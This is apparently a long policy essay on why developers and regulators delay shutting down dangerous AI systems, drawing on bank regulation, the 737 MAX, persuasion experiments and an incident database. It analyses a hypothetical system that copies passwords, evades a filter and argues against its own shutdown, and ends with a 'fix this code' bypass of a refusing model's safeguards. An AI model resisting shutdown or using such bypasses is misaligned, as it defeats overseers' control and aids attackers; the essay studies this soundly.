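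Fifty students chose between pairs of options, such as two student loan plans, in versions that varied which option was already in place and which would take effect if they did nothing. When a student's choices in two versions conflicted, the switch was toward inaction 72% of the time and toward the existing option only 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. In a further experiment, 25 students let an unwanted change go through in 27% of cases but blocked a change they had earlier preferred in only 10%.

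If omission bias carries over to shutdown decisions, its effect depends heavily on the default. It favors running a system already in use, which stays on unless the regulator acts, but it favors caution with a new system that needs the regulator's approval. Inside a developer, a launch with a fixed date may go ahead unless someone objects, which would make release the default even though the system isn't yet in use. Ritov and Baron suggest that rules could require a decision either way, so that continuing would be an act just as stopping is.

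Their earlier work on vaccination shows why people might prefer a worse outcome that they didn't cause. In *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990), 53 students imagined a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but kills some children. Each student gave the highest rate of vaccine deaths at which they thought the government should make vaccination compulsory. Vaccination would save lives overall at any rate up to 9 in 10,000. Only 9% gave an answer that high, and 23% would accept no vaccine deaths.

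In some questions of a second experiment, students read that only children in a particular risk group could die from the vaccine, and that no test could identify those children. The overall danger was the same as before, but students accepted about 4.4 deaths per 10,000 for their own child, compared with about 5.5. When the undetectable risk group was for the disease instead, their answers did not change significantly. Similarly, an official might delay shutting down an AI system because the effect on hospitals is uncertain, yet not be moved to act by uncertainty about what the system might do.

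Researchers disagree about how strong this bias is. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether the vaccination studies show it at all. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found an average effect of a little under half a standard deviation, with some signs that journals had favored positive results. The effect was stronger when people judged how wrong or blameworthy an act was than when they made decisions. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, part of an online record of repeated experiments, lists a successful replication in which 313 people rated harm caused by acting as more immoral than harm caused by failing to act. So the bias may influence officials mainly through the blame they expect from others.

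Regulators might even lean toward shutting a system down. Ritov and Baron mention that people in positions of responsibility can favor action over inaction. The 2022 review found some sign that responsibility changes the effect, but it included too few studies to support a firm conclusion. An official who feels personally responsible for preventing disasters may regard leaving a dangerous system on as something he or she has done.

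Once a regulator has shut a system down, staying off becomes the default, and the same habits could delay a justified restart. Few governments have planned for this. Perez examined forty laws, guidelines and other documents on AI governance, and none fully set out how to coordinate a shutdown and when operation may resume.

### Defending a choice one made

The psychologist Barry Staw noticed that people sometimes put more money into a project after getting bad news about it. In his 1976 study, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, 240 business students played an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division got the first round of money, and others learned that an earlier executive had chosen. They then read that the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million. Students who had picked a failing division themselves gave it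 about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave the chosen division about $8 million to $9 million.

The usual explanation for why people stick with a failing decision is that they want to prove they were right to make it. They may also still believe their original reasons, which is less irrational. Either way, someone who had no part in the decision is more likely to abandon it.

Later replications have had mixed results. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists that failure and a second replication with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. The effect is probably real in some circumstances, but Staw's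 original figures are a poor guide to its size.

In a developer, escalation would usually mean adding another patch rather than spending more on a bad project. For example, if testers found that the system had copied passwords, the team that launched it might add a filter. If testers then found that the system had gotten around the filter, the team might add a monitor. Each step may be reasonable, since a restriction can be better than a shutdown when the danger is moderate. But the people who judge whether the last patch worked are the ones who said the system was ready. A regulator could do the same by attaching one more condition to a license it had granted.

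The shutdown rule can include the cost of admitting a mistake. Let e be what a decider loses in standing by contradicting its own earlier approval. It loses e whenever it stops the system, whether or not the system was really dangerous, so it stops when

p > (b + e) / (b + h).

An official who feels a tenth of both losses (b = 0.1, h = 9.9) has a threshold of 1% without any earlier approval. If e is 0.3, the threshold rises to 4%. But the earlier approval would also make a disaster worse for the official, because people would blame whoever allowed the system's release. If that doubles h to 19.8, the threshold falls back to about 2%. Earlier approval therefore gives the official a reason to stop early as well as a reason to wait.

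Adding the same 0.3 to the illustrative developer raises its threshold from 17% to about 25%. These figures are invented, like the others, and a developer's pride in a system its staff spent years building might be much stronger than a regulator's pride in a file it approved.

One remedy is to have different people make the original decision and the later decision about whether to continue. Most of the evidence for this advice came from students, so the management researcher Dunegan tested it in a working organization and found conditional support. A developer could give the power to withdraw a model to someone who took no part in launching it. In a company where the founders approve every major release, that person would still be overruling the founders.

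### Bank closures that came too late

In a 1993 paper, *Self-Interested Bank Regulation*, the banking economists Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor showed how a rational supervisor could delay closing a bank to hide an earlier failure. Part of a supervisor's job is to stop banks from taking dangerous risks, but outsiders can't directly observe how good it is at this. If the supervisor closes a bank, everyone learns that the bank went wrong under its supervision. A supervisor that cares about its reputation will therefore close banks less readily than the public would want.

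A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates the temptation to keep a bad bank open. Suppose that able and less able supervisors are equally common, and that 10% of banks go bad under an able supervisor and 30% under a less able one. A supervisor's reputation is the probability people assign to its being able, which starts at 50%. If people learn that the bank has gone bad, this falls to 25%, because 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. If the bank turns out to be sound, it rises to about 56%. Closing a bad bank therefore lowers the supervisor's reputation to 25% at once. If the supervisor waits, and the bank has a 30% chance of recovering before anyone notices, the supervisor's expected reputation is 0.3 × 56% + 0.7 × 25%, or about 34%. Waiting also delays the bad news, perhaps until the supervisor has another job.

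This motive is different from fear of complaints. In Leaver's model, a tough decision improves a regulator's reputation if it proves correct, whereas in Boot and Thakor's even a correct closure damages it, because the closure is evidence that something went wrong earlier. The motive would weaken if a large collapse made the supervisor look worse than a small one, as it probably would. A supervisor that had never been responsible for the bank would not have this motive.

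The American savings-and-loan crisis is the best-known case of forbearance, a regulator's decision not to use a closure power whose conditions are met. Savings and loan associations took deposits and made long home loans at fixed rates. When interest rates soared around 1980, the associations had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages, and many became insolvent. Their federal regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, lowered the capital requirement from 5% to 4% in 1980 and to 3% in 1982. It also loosened the accounting rules, so insolvent firms could look healthy.

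In 1983, closing the insolvent associations would have cost an estimated $25 billion. By 1995 more than a thousand had failed, and the total cost had reached about $153 billion, most of it paid by taxpayers. Part of the increase came from the associations' new freedom to make risky loans and from falling property prices in several states. But delay also contributed, because owners who had lost their own money had a strong incentive to gamble with their depositors' money, since the government would cover the losses.

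The Board's reputation can explain only part of the delay, because a regulator with no earlier decisions to defend might have waited too. The fund that insured the deposits held about $6 billion in 1983, so the Board could not have paid for all the closures. Congress and the administration had little interest in asking taxpayers for the rest. Interest rates were also likely to fall at some point, and when they did, some associations recovered.

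Elections also affect when governments act on failing banks. Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç's *The Politics of Bank Failures* (2005) examines large private banks in 21 emerging economies during the 1990s, about a quarter of which failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its license before an election than after one, even after adjusting for the state of the economy and of the banks. Politicians may have feared voters' anger over a closure, or may have wanted to hide failures from their own time in office. The study can't fully separate these motives, but either one makes the timing of a closure depend more on the election calendar than on the bank's condition.

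A government that had publicly approved a frontier AI system could face the same temptation before an election. A developer could face it in the weeks before a stock market listing, when withdrawing its main product would cost the company far more than it would a year earlier or later.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Banking regulators seldom face the same closure decision at the same moment, but in March 2019 aviation regulators in many countries had to decide at once whether to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes had crashed within five months, one in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators later established that in both crashes, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. In the first days after the second crash, regulators knew only that the two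 flights seemed similar.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017. The European and Chinese regulators had also accepted it, but relied largely on the FAA's work.

| Date in March 2019 | Body | Action and stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | China's regulator | Ordered Chinese airlines to stop flying the aircraft, citing similarities between the crashes |
| 11 | FAA | Told other regulators that it had no data yet on which to act |
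| 12 | Boeing | Expressed full confidence in the aircraft and saw no basis for new guidance to airlines |
| 12 | European regulator | Suspended flights as a precaution |
| 12 | FAA | Said its review had found no systemic problem and gave no basis for a grounding |
| 13 | Canada's regulator | Closed its airspace to the aircraft, citing new satellite tracking data |
| 13 | FAA | Grounded the aircraft, citing refined satellite data and evidence from the crash site |
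| 13 | Boeing | Recommended suspending the whole fleet of 371 aircraft "out of an abundance of caution" |

The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, grounded it later than regulators that had only accepted its certificate, as Boot and Thakor's model would predict. It also had a more recent decision to defend. After the crash in Indonesia, it ordered airlines to add a procedure to their flight manuals but let the aircraft keep flying. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it wasn't fixed, but the agency left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on new software. Grounding it in March 2019 meant accepting that both the certification and the decision after the first crash had been wrong.

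The FAA said it was waiting for data, and there is good evidence that this was sincere. Canada, which had not led the original certification, grounded the aircraft on the same day as the FAA and gave much the same reason. The FAA has traditionally grounded aircraft because of technical findings, not because crashes looked similar. But in its statement of 12 March, it put the burden of proof on those who wanted to ground the aircraft. Two similar crashes of a new model within five months were already evidence, and grounding it for a few days would have done little harm compared with a third crash.

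Some people suspected other regulators of acting for commercial reasons. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner, and Europe is home to Airbus. But Singapore and Australia, which build no large airliners, had also suspended flights by 12 March. Lower dependence on the aircraft does not explain China's decision, since its airlines had nearly a hundred of them, compared with about seventy in the United States. Regulatory capture could also explain the FAA's delay. Boeing's chief executive called President Trump on 12 March to say that the aircraft was safe, and the FAA had long let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work.

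The FAA was also badly informed. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that its employees had deceived the agency about MCAS. If the FAA had known how the software worked, it might have acted sooner, even though it had its own earlier approval to defend.

No MAX crashed between 11 and 13 March, so the two-day difference harmed nobody. The damaging delay came after the first crash, and every regulator shared it. China and Europe also left the aircraft flying for more than four months, although they had not seen the FAA's December estimate. Having less to defend made regulators act faster once the danger was plain to everyone, but it didn't help them recognize the danger when the evidence was thin.

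Boeing had the most information and the largest stake in its earlier decisions. It knew how MCAS worked and had spent months preparing a fix, but it recommended grounding the plane only on the day its own regulator ordered it. In this case the developer acted no sooner than the regulator most attached to its own earlier approval, and later than regulators that knew much less.

The FAA later showed that a regulator can quickly ground an aircraft it has certified. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight over Oregon. Nobody died, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. The criticism it had received in 2019 had probably made it more willing to act. The case was also easier because workers had failed to install some bolts, and the FAA could admit this without conceding that the design it had approved was unsafe.

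### A regulator with nothing to defend

A regulator of frontier AI has no earlier approval to contradict if the law never required it to approve models. As Perez points out, the US executive order of June 2026 on AI expressly declined to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. A week later, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, one of which had been released to the public only three days earlier. Nobody in the government had to explain why it had certified a model it now considered dangerous. The government did have some involvement, though, because it was helping to run the program that gave a small group of cyber-defenders the more powerful version.

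A regulator can also build a record of approval without issuing a license. Suppose a developer sends it a safety report every quarter and it raises no objection. After a year, it has let the system pass four times. If the fifth report describes the same password copying in slightly more detail and the regulator acts on it, people may ask why it ignored the other four. A government testing institute that has published a favorable evaluation is in a similar position.

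Staff turnover could weaken this attachment. It deprives a regulator of expertise, but it also brings in officials who did not make the earlier decisions. Staw's results suggest that these officials would be more willing to change course, although the water commissioner experiment suggests that their predecessors' choices would still influence them. A developer might benefit in the same way from appointing a new chief executive, but a company still run by its founders can't easily shed its attachment to earlier decisions.

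Licensing lets a regulator stop a dangerous system before anyone depends on it, when doing nothing keeps the system out of use. But if the danger appears after approval, the regulator has its own earlier decision to defend. A second body that had no part in the license could decide whether to withdraw it, but it would have to learn the system from the beginning.

An earlier approval alone is unlikely to make a regulator as reluctant as the developer to switch the system off. The official with b at 0.1 and h at 9.9 would need an e of about 2.4, eight times the figure used above, to reach the developer's 25% threshold. But an earlier approval could lead an official with little to lose from a disaster to leave the system running after the developer had decided to switch it off. With h at only 0.5, the official's threshold is about 17% with no approval to defend, and an e of 0.3 raises it to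 67%.

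## How the system's own arguments would act on each body

Money, fear of blame and attachment to earlier decisions mainly affect how much danger a body will tolerate. A system that argues for staying on can also change how much danger the body believes there is. The developer and the regulator would hear much the same arguments, but they would start out tolerating different amounts of danger, and the developer could check some of the claims more easily.

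### What a system could argue

When testers ask the system in the running example about the copied passwords, it could reply that hospitals depend on it. If true, this raises B, society's loss from a false shutdown. It could point to a flaw in the evidence, such as contradictory instructions in the trials, which would lower p, the probability that the system is dangerous. It could add that rival companies will not stop, which raises r, the share of the harm that would happen anyway. It could also claim to have interests that a shutdown would damage.

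Either body can check the hospitals' losses by calling the hospitals. The developer is better placed to check the trials, because it has the records and can run them again. Claims about rivals are predictions, so neither body can do much more than guess whether they are true. There is also no accepted test for whether an AI system has interests.

A system's argument against a shutdown can mislead even when it is true. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes "shutdown avoidance" as arguing against a shutdown with objections that sound practical but serve to keep an AI system running, such as the risks of a transition, money already spent, lost institutional memory and users' dependence. A well-behaved model would assess the decision on its merits and offer to help with the transition. But the hospitals' dependence is real whether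 the system is safe or dangerous, so an official can't dismiss the point as a pretext or take it as a sign of safety.

Some models have resisted or argued against shutdown in tests, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether those results are enough to predict catastrophic resistance from future models.

### How far each body would have to move

How strong an argument must be is easiest to see in odds. A 10% probability of danger means odds of 1 to 9. New evidence multiplies or divides the odds by an amount that depends on how much more often it would appear with a safe system than with a dangerous one. If both kinds of system would produce an equally polished defense, the defense itself should not change the odds.

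A fact that someone has checked, however, can change the odds of danger. Suppose contradictory instructions would turn up in the trials of 80% of safe systems with this test record, but only 20% of dangerous ones. If the testers confirm that the instructions were contradictory, the odds of danger fall from 1:9 to 1:36, or from a 10% probability to about 2.7%.

The illustrative developer, whose finances give it a 17% threshold, would keep running a system with a 10% probability of danger even if the system made no argument. A regulator that faces many protesting users but is also likely to be blamed for a disaster has a threshold of 2.4%, or odds of 1 to 40. To stay on, the system would have to argue the odds of danger down about 4.4-fold, so the fourfold cut above would fall just short. A regulator that expects to escape most of the blame has a 9% threshold, or odds of 1 to 10, and would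 need almost no persuading.

| Decider | Threshold | Cut in the odds needed, starting from 10% danger | Cut in the odds needed, starting from 30% danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 17% | None | 2.1-fold |
| Regulator unlikely to take the blame | 9% | 1.1-fold | 4.3-fold |
| Regulator likely to take the blame | 2.4% | 4.4-fold | 17-fold |
| Society as a whole | 1% | 11-fold | 42-fold |

The last column shows that the developer can be persuaded. If its testers put the danger at 30%, it would stop the system unless something halved the odds. An argument that did so would lead the developer, but neither regulator, to keep the system running.

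Arguments about the users' losses raise the threshold for shutdown instead. A decider with society's 1% threshold who puts the danger at 10% would have to cut the odds of danger 11-fold before keeping the system running. If the system convinces it that a shutdown would do three times as much harm as it had thought, the threshold rises to about 2.9% and the cut needed falls to about 3.7-fold. A system can therefore get closer to avoiding a shutdown by combining a modest argument about the evidence with a modest argument about the hospitals than by making either one alone.

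### What experiments on AI persuasion have found

The strongest evidence that AI systems can out-argue people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell people whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

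The human persuaders were experienced, apart from one group of ordinary online workers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three later tried again after about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI that had beaten them.

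| Human persuaders | How far they shifted opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points. Of the people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

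The AI's advantage seems to come from the speed and volume of its writing. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People could barely tell when their partner was giving them false information.

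*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues and found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. The developer controls those methods, which are additional training and instructions. So when a regulator questions a system, the developer has already shaped it and may have told it what to argue. This is worrying for a body that has to decide by evening, because the system could produce forty reasons to stay on while the testers were still checking the third.

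Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in experiments with 19,145 people that seven leading models persuaded better than standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Knowing that an argument comes from a machine may not protect people. Stanford (2025) describes experiments in which everyone read the same message against their own view, written by the researchers, and those who believed AI had written it were more receptive. But officials might be more suspicious of an AI that argues for its own survival than of one that argues about vaccines.

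The effects also fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the shift in opinion produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would help little in an emergency. It might matter in a proceeding as long as the one over Makena, although the system or its developer could repeat the arguments many times before it ended.

### Listeners with something to lose

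People might resist persuasion more when a mistake would cost them money than when they are only agreeing with a stranger about a policy. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either a human or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders also earned money for succeeding.

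People working alone got 70.2% of the answers right. This rose to 82.4% when the AI argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders who argued for the wrong answer lowered it only to 62.4%. The misleading AI cut the odds of a correct answer about 1.9-fold, and the misleading humans about 1.4-fold. In a second study, another model, DeepSeek v3, cut the odds about 2.2-fold when it argued for the wrong answer.

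If an AI system could move an official's odds by a similar amount, it would easily sway the regulator with the 9% threshold in the 10% case but fall well short with the regulator with the 2.4% threshold. It would also nearly persuade the developer to keep the system on in the 30% case. This is only a rough guide, because the share of a crowd that answers a quiz correctly differs from one official's estimate of a rare danger, and a quiz reward is very different from responsibility for a disaster.

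Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) also put small sums of money at stake in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either chat with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favored the same side. In the financial task, people could keep a bonus or risk it on the investment plan they had just chosen, and those who had talked to the model were more likely to risk it. In the health task, about food supplements, the model did worse than the cards on one measure when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Results also differed between India and the other two countries. So a finding about politics or investments may not carry over to a decision about a shutdown.

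None of these studies tested officials, safety engineers or anyone else whose job is to decide whether to stop something. The "expert humans" in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' title were the persuaders. Their listeners were volunteers from online surveys who had no role in the policies they discussed. Real decision-makers would know more, talk to each other and have longer to think. But the models in these experiments are older than the systems a developer or regulator would now have to judge, and newer ones may argue better.

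### The developer's staff and the regulator's staff

A developer's staff work with the system all day. Claude models already write most of Anthropic's code, and staff who have to decide about a system might ask that same system to summarize the test records or draft the memo. The system could then influence their decision through the summary, even if no one asked it to make a case. Staff also have reasons to welcome its conclusions, since they own shares in the company and have spent years building the system.

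But familiarity can make people harder to fool. In the quiz experiments, Liu and colleagues found that Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about a point with each question. After people clearly saw it argue for a wrong answer, they followed it less often, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. They didn't adjust this way for human persuaders. Engineers who have watched a system make confident mistakes for months would probably discount its account of the password copying too. Unlike the quiz takers, though, the engineers have a stake in the AI being right.

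Experience of this kind matters less if the developer has already made up its mind. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded humans by 3.7 points among people who already leaned toward the proposal and by 8.7 among those who leaned against it, partly because the first group had less room to move. A developer with a 17% threshold is like the first group. At a 10% probability of danger, the system's arguments would not change its decision, although they might make the staff more comfortable with it.

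A regulator's officials are more likely than the developer's staff to be hearing the arguments for the first time. They also know less about the system, and AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4. Officials may also have a legal duty to hear the other side, as the FDA did before it could withdraw Makena. Even if the system did not appear at the hearing, the developer could use it to write its submissions, and officials would read the system's arguments at whatever length the rules allowed.

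A hearing also has the advantage that someone usually argues against the company. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 507 people who had no expertise in the ten scientific subjects it covered. Some questioned a single AI model that argued for one of two statements, possibly the false one, and their accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Others read a debate between two copies of the model on opposite sides, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

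An official or a developer's executive who questions only the system is in the position of the people who heard a single advocate. An official who also hears from independent testers is closer to those who read a debate. More than 40% of the people who read a debate still chose the wrong statement, and the researchers had divided the starting beliefs about evenly between right and wrong. Debate gave non-experts a better chance of choosing correctly than a single advocate did, but it would be a weak basis for overruling testers who had found a fault.

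The regulator also has less to gain from agreeing with the system. Its officials own no shares in it and use it less to run their agency, if at all, than the developer does to run its company. The exception is an official who expects a lot of protest from users and little blame for a disaster, because a fluent argument gives that official a respectable reason for a decision that already appeals to them. The 9% regulator needs only a 1.1-fold cut in the odds, so almost any plausible point would be enough.

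So the system's arguments would probably reverse more decisions at a regulator than at a developer. At 10% danger, the illustrative developer would already keep the system running, while the regulator would have stopped it and might now leave it on. Even if the regulator gave way completely, it would only make the same choice the developer had made from the start.

### When the system appeals to its own interests

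The last of the four arguments is the hardest to answer with evidence, and one developer has begun to respond to it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and with them Anthropic could run a retired model again. The company also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences about future models, but it did not promise to act on them.

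Anthropic gave several reasons for its promises. Some users value particular models, as the protest over GPT-4o at OpenAI showed, and researchers still have a lot to learn from old ones. Anthropic also hoped that models would be less likely to resist retirement if it was handled in ways they found less troubling. Its most speculative reason was that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the promises as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, and wanted more practical ways of keeping old models available.

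In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its own retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardize the interviews and give more support to users who had grown attached to a model, and the company did both. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, and Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026. The following month, Anthropic said in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it would keep the model available to paying users of its chat service and to others on request. Opus 3 had also asked for somewhere to publish its "musings and reflections", and Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff review the essays before posting them but don't edit them.

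Opus 3 didn't argue against retirement and described itself as "at peace with my own retirement". Anthropic also didn't suspect it of being dangerous, so the case is a poor test of what the company would do with a system that had copied passwords. But it does illustrate the attachment that developers can feel, which a dangerous system could also inspire. Among its reasons for choosing Opus 3, Anthropic mentioned the model's sensitivity and playfulness and said that many people loved it, "both inside and outside Anthropic".

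The case for listening to the system is that it might have interests. Nobody knows whether models do, and Anthropic says it is still unsure of their moral status. If they do, a company that ignored those interests would be doing harm on a large scale, while an interview and some storage cost very little. On this view, a body deciding on a shutdown should include the system's own loss in B, along with its users' losses.

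Under the shutdown rule, if the system's own loss is as large as everyone else's combined, B doubles from 1 to 2 and society's threshold rises from 1% to about 2%. To justify leaving the system on at a 10% probability of danger, B would have to reach 11, so the system's loss would have to be ten times everyone else's combined. Counting each running copy of the system as a separate being might produce a loss that large, but whether copies count separately is at least as uncertain as whether they count at all.

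The main objection is that the system's statements are weak evidence of its interests. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people who don't want to die, and a developer can train a model to express contentment or distress. Anthropic itself calls the interviews imperfect and says that the context and the model's trust in the company can bias the answers. A policy of giving weight to stated preferences would also favor the systems that expressed them most movingly, including any dangerous systems that learned to do so.

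Commercial interest makes the objection stronger. A developer that wanted to resist a shutdown order could present its model as a being that wants to go on living, and the developer would have both trained the model and conducted the interview. An outside regulator would have good reason to ask for independent evidence before giving the claim any weight. A regulator legally required to protect the public might not be able to consider the claim at all, so it would be less open to this argument than a developer with a published policy of taking models' preferences seriously.

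Keeping the weights weakens much of the argument, whichever side is right about moral status. A body that keeps them can shut a system down without destroying it, and can restart it if the testers turn out to have been wrong. For the system, a false shutdown is then closer to an interruption than to a death, so there is less reason to count its loss heavily in B. Anthropic has continued to retire models. According to its *Model deprecations*, it gave customers two months' notice on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5.

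## Who has stopped AI systems, and who has not

Perez found that when an AI system does harm, usually nobody stops it. The study drew on the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalog of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 to develop a method and studied the other 1,400.

### What the incident record can show

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read each incident separately, following instructions Perez had fixed beforehand. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether anyone could have stopped it. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, or about 80%, the system kept running or the harm ran its course. The system was stopped in the other 241.

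| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organization's decision, such as a developer's withdrawal | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day because it had begun posting racist messages. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX, and in 2021 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless-testing permit of Pony.ai, a self-driving company.

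The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents. Most incidents ended without a stop, and two coders who usually answer "no stop" will often agree by chance. On a scale that corrects for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46. Perez settled the disagreements, then checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the answer in five. Those 24 were deliberately drawn from the harder cases, so that error rate can't be applied to the whole database. Settling the disagreements the other way would have raised the share of incidents with no stop to about 86%.

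The main finding is fairly secure, but 76 private stops and 58 agency orders don't show that private organizations are more willing to stop a system. To compare willingness, we would need to know how many chances each group had. A developer can nearly always switch off its own product, while an agency can act only where the law lets it. If private organizations could have acted in all 1,213 incidents and agencies in only 200, then private organizations stopped about 6% of the systems they could have stopped and agencies stopped 29%. The 200 is invented, because nobody has counted the incidents in which agencies could have acted.

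Perez's other results suggest that agencies often had no way to stop a system. In 632 of the 972 incidents without a stop, stopping the system was possible in principle, but nobody had a usable means of doing it. Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. The split depends heavily on classing deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. For agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, the missing element was usually technical. In the remaining 340 incidents, someone could have stopped the system and didn't, but the figures don't show who.

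The database also leaves out most false alarms. If an official switched off a safe system as a precaution, there would be no reported harm from AI, so the case would not normally appear. Without the rate of false shutdowns, it is impossible to tell whether a body that stops more systems demands less evidence or has better information. The database also misses cases where a developer found a fault in testing and withdrew the model before anyone got hurt, since reporters might never hear of them. This probably makes developers look less willing to stop their systems than they are.

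One result does bear on frontier systems. People stopped 18% of the non-agentic systems, 23% of those that assisted a human decision and 32% of the agentic ones. Perez can't tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous, and the models agreed less often about how autonomous a system was than about whether someone had stopped it. Most of the incidents involved deepfakes, misinformation or biased classification, so the database contains few decisions like the one about the system that copied passwords.

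### Drugs that companies withdrew themselves

Medicine has a longer record, with the same counting problem. In 2016, Igho Onakpoya, Carl Heneghan and Jeffrey Aronson published a review of 462 medicines withdrawn in at least one country between 1953 and 2013 because of harmful side effects. The median delay between the first report of a side effect and the first withdrawal was six years. Only 43 of the drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Some were never sold elsewhere, but the pattern also suggests that authorities reached different decisions on similar evidence.

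Such withdrawals are hard to classify as the manufacturer's decision or the regulator's. In September 2004, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, which had earned about $2.5 billion the year before, after its own trial found that long-term users had more heart attacks and strokes. The FDA had not ordered this. Seven months later, Pfizer withdrew a similar drug, Bextra, because the FDA asked it to, though this too was formally the company's decision.

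Vioxx is the best evidence that a company will sometimes stop a major product before its regulator does. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, and its shares fell by more than a quarter in a day. But a trial had already pointed to a heart attack risk in 2000, and Merck had argued that the comparison drug was protecting the heart. In 2002 Merck and the FDA agreed on a stronger warning and left the drug on sale. Both had a reason to act for four years, and Merck acted when a later trial of its own made other explanations unlikely.

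### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government forced a frontier developer to withdraw a model for the first time. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. The public got Fable 5, which used classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and divert risky ones to a weaker model).

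Researchers at Amazon soon found a gap in Fable's safeguards. The model refused to review code for security problems, but it wrote patches when asked to "fix this code" (Kahn 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). Since the model had to find a flaw to repair it, an attacker could use the same request to locate flaws. The researchers then turned the output by hand into scripts that tested the patches. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

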